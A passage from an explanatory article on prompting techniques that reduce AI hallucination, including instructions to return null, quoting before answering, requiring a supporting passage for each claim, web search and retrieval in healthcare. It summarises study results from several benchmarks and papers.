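Earn Honest Dollar's *Calling the AI bluff* tested an instruction of this kind in September 2026. The company, which runs a marketplace where AI agents buy and sell services, asked 16 models to extract details such as prices and authors from web pages. The pages it scored lacked the requested detail but contained something similar, such as an old price marked "Was $493.00". One version of the prompt told the models not to guess and to return "null" (an empty value) for anything not on the page, and the other left out this instruction.

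The instruction reduced the share of cases with invented details from 70.7% to 20.2%, and all 16 models improved. Gemini 3.8 Flash invented the detail on 14 of 36 pages without the instruction and on one page with it. Solar Pro 4 invented it on 35 pages without the instruction and on 19 with it.

Each model was tested only once with each prompt, so small differences between models mean little, but chance can't explain a 50-point drop across all of them. The scores cover only pages where the detail was missing, so they don't show how often the instruction made a model return "null" when the page did contain the answer.

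"Null" also lets a model mark information as missing without breaking the required format. GPT-5.2 didn't have that option in the strict-format questions about missing images. In an ordinary chat, the instruction "Write 'not stated' for anything that isn't in the document" would serve the same purpose.

### Quoting before answering

For documents longer than 20,000 tokens (about 70,000 characters of English), Anthropic recommends having Claude copy out relevant quotations first. In its example, Claude reviews a privacy policy for compliance with data protection law. The prompt instructs Claude to extract exact quotations, to write "No relevant quotes found" if there are none, and to base its analysis only on the numbered quotations.

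When a model quotes a document, the user can search the document for each quotation. It is less clear whether quoting also makes the answers more accurate. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025) tested the order of quoting and answering with GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5. The table gives the paper's accuracy results for two sets of classification tasks.

| Task set and model | Answer only | Answer, then quote | Quote, then answer |
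|---|---|---|---|
| First set, GPT-4 | 89.3% | 89.7% | 86.1% |
| First set, Gemini 1.5 | 89.2% | 88.5% | 87.4% |
| Second set, GPT-4 | 84.3% | 87.0% | 83.3% |
| Second set, Gemini 1.5 | 82.0% | 83.7% | 84.1% |

Quoting first lowered accuracy in three of the four rows and raised it in one, so these results don't support the claim that quoting improves answers. Both models are old, though, and quoting first may help more with very long documents, where the relevant passage is harder to find.

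The models could copy text reliably, but choosing the right text mattered more. On the second set, both models reached 94.7% when the researchers supplied the right evidence along with the document. A model that starts with an irrelevant quotation doesn't have that evidence pointed out, and if the prompt restricts it to its quotations, it can't use the passage it overlooked.

Current systems still have difficulty choosing the right passages. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about research papers only with passages copied from them. The system can't invent text, but it can select passages that are irrelevant or incomplete. The researchers compared its selections with those of human experts, using a score from 0 to 100 that penalizes both missing and unnecessary words. The best general language model scored 48.7, and a much smaller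 model trained for the task scored 53.6.

### A source for every claim

Quotations can also come after the answer. In Anthropic's example, Claude writes a press release based on product briefs. The prompt tells it to write a draft, then look for a direct quotation that supports each claim, delete any claim without one, and mark the gap with empty brackets. The brackets show the user where Claude removed a claim.

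A quotation can be genuine but support only part of a claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of clinical claims, measured how much the wording of the request affects this. The original prompt asked 14 models for a short passage copied from the source. A second run changed only that description, asking for a passage that "supports EVERY point the claim makes".

Under a strict standard, the share of supported claims rose for every model, by 11.3 percentage points on average. Quotations became about 27% longer. The share of claims with a citation and the models' reliability in copying text exactly hardly changed. The original prompt had therefore produced many real quotations that were too short to support the whole claim.

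Not every model follows such a prompt. With the revised wording, GPT-5-mini gave a citation for 99.5% of its claims, but the older GPT-4.1-mini did so for only 36.3%. If a user told GPT-4.1-mini to delete claims without a quotation, it might delete most of its answer, including claims that the document supports.

Models can also check citations that someone else has written. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) examined this for legal texts and found that models often accepted a page because it was on the right topic. Some invented a reason why it supported the claim. The researchers revised the prompt to ask whether the particular page supports the claim and whether any quoted words appear on it, and added an example of a citation to the wrong page of the right case.

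On hard cases, recall rose by 9.7 to 27.8 points on one set of citations and by 6.5 to 35.5 points on another. Most models had already scored above 95% on easy cases. GPT-5 improved by 10.5 points even where the claim contained no quotation, so it was doing more than matching words. However, a stricter prompt may also reject some good citations, which recall doesn't measure.

These findings suggest a wording like this:

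> Use only the attached report. After each claim, copy a passage from the report that supports every part of the claim. If you can't find one, replace the claim with REMOVED.

No one has tested this exact combination. Looking up a few of the passages is still worthwhile, because the same model writes each claim and checks whether the quotation supports it.

### Naming a source without supplying it

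An older technique asks the model to answer as if from a particular source, without giving it the text. *According to* (2023) tried several such prompts on ChatGPT. The best was "Respond to this question using only information that can be attributed to Wikipedia".

Prompts that told ChatGPT to rely on sources such as Wikipedia made its answers overlap more with Wikipedia's wording, and accuracy improved by up to 6% on Natural Questions and 2.5% on HotpotQA. Prompts that told the model not to rely on such sources left the overlap unchanged or reduced it.

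This technique still relies on recall, because the model has no article in front of it. It might help the model retrieve a fact it has stored, but it can't supply one the model never learned, such as a person's birthday, and the model can still write an encyclopedic sentence about that fact. *Verifiable by Design* (2024) later replaced the instruction with training. It sampled several responses to a prompt and trained the model to prefer the ones that quoted more from a chosen collection of text. Many chatbots can now search the web, so a user who wants information from Wikipedia can ask the chatbot to open the article.

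### What web search changes

With web search, the model finds the documents itself, which works very well for short factual questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search. In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, GPT-5 got 49% of those questions right when the prompt included no scoring rule.

Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to be difficult even for models that can search the web. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second language model reads the conversation and writes two follow-up questions, and every question asks for inline citations. To limit costs, the researchers used 100 opening questions in each subject except programming, where they used all 200.

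For every subject except programming, an automated judge picks out claims, looks for the cited sources and reads their full text, including PDF files. A claim counts as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist, the citation's details are wrong, or the source doesn't support the claim. For programming, a whole response counts as hallucinated if it invents a software package or function, or gets a function's inputs wrong. On more than 120 claims about research, the judge agreed with two human annotators 97% of the time on whether the reference was correct and 88% of the time on whether it supported the claim.

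Online posts disagree about whether search helped. The published rates settle the matter for the two models tested both ways.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | Same, with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Same, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
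| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved Claude's average hallucination rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter, but both models' rates remained high. With search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse in law and Claude did slightly worse in programming, though both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

The test counts a true statement as hallucinated if its citation doesn't support it, so these rates don't mean that 30% or 38% of what the models wrote was false. The test is also weighted towards questions about details that rarely appear online. Both models date from late 2025, and newer ones may do better.

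### Invented sources and real sources that don't fit

Fan and colleagues published separate rates for bad references and unsupported content in the research questions. A claim can fail both tests, but subtracting the share of claims with a bad reference from the total share of hallucinated claims gives the share that cite a real source that doesn't support them.

| Version | Source invented or misdescribed | Real source, claim unsupported | Real source, claim supported |
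|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| Same, with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Same, with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |

Search removed most of the bad references in both models. Among claims that cited a real source, the share the source didn't support also fell, from 66% to 49% for GPT-5.2 and from 74% to 24% for Claude. But because more of GPT-5.2's claims now cited real sources, almost half of all its claims still cited a real source that didn't support them, about as many as before.

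Part of the problem was that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, and the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they found. Fan and colleagues think the difference between GPT-5.2 and Claude is probably explained by their sources, since GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often and Claude relied more on encyclopedic pages. A user who has the paper could attach it, so that the model doesn't have to rely on what the search returned.

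As with the altered references that Niimi found, looking up the title won't reveal that a real source doesn't support the claim, so the user has to read the source. Asking the model for the supporting passage along with the link makes this quicker, because the user can search for those words in it.

In the subjects that required citations, hallucination rates also rose later in the conversation, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer appeared again. The model receives the whole conversation each time it answers, including its own mistakes. A user could keep those mistakes out of the prompt by starting a new conversation for a follow-up question and including only the sources they have checked.

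Fan and colleagues also ran a smaller test with 350 short questions, some about obscure works of art and research papers and some about invented ones. Models abstained more often on the invented works and struggled more with the obscure real ones, perhaps because they had learned just enough about those to guess. This is a good reason to switch on search for real but little-known subjects, even if the chatbot seems to recognize the name.

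### Retrieval in healthcare

Medical researchers have studied retrieval more than any other remedy for hallucination. Basu and Huynh (2026), in *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, reviewed 44 studies published between January 2019 and April 2025, 18 of which covered retrieval. They report that retrieval reduced hallucinations by 30–50%. Systems in which people checked the output reduced them by 85–95%, but these systems need continuing work from experts.

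The 30–50% figure is a range of reported results. Basu and Huynh didn't combine them into one estimate because the studies differed too much in design and in what they measured. They rated 11 of the 44 studies as high quality, 26 as moderate and 7 as low. Common weaknesses were small test sets and a lack of testing in clinical practice. Only 30 of the 44 were original research articles, and 7 were systematic reviews, so some evidence may be counted more than once.

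The review supports retrieval as a way to reduce errors, but it is a poor basis for predicting how much retrieval will help a particular hospital. Systems had trouble finding information about rare conditions, where a model is also least likely to answer correctly without retrieval. Basu and Huynh also cite a warning that retrieval systems may reinforce a patient's misconception by giving correct information that seems to confirm it.

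A relative reduction also doesn't show how many errors remain. If a system hallucinated in 20 of 100 answers, a 30–50% reduction would still leave 10 to 14 hallucinated answers for a doctor to find.
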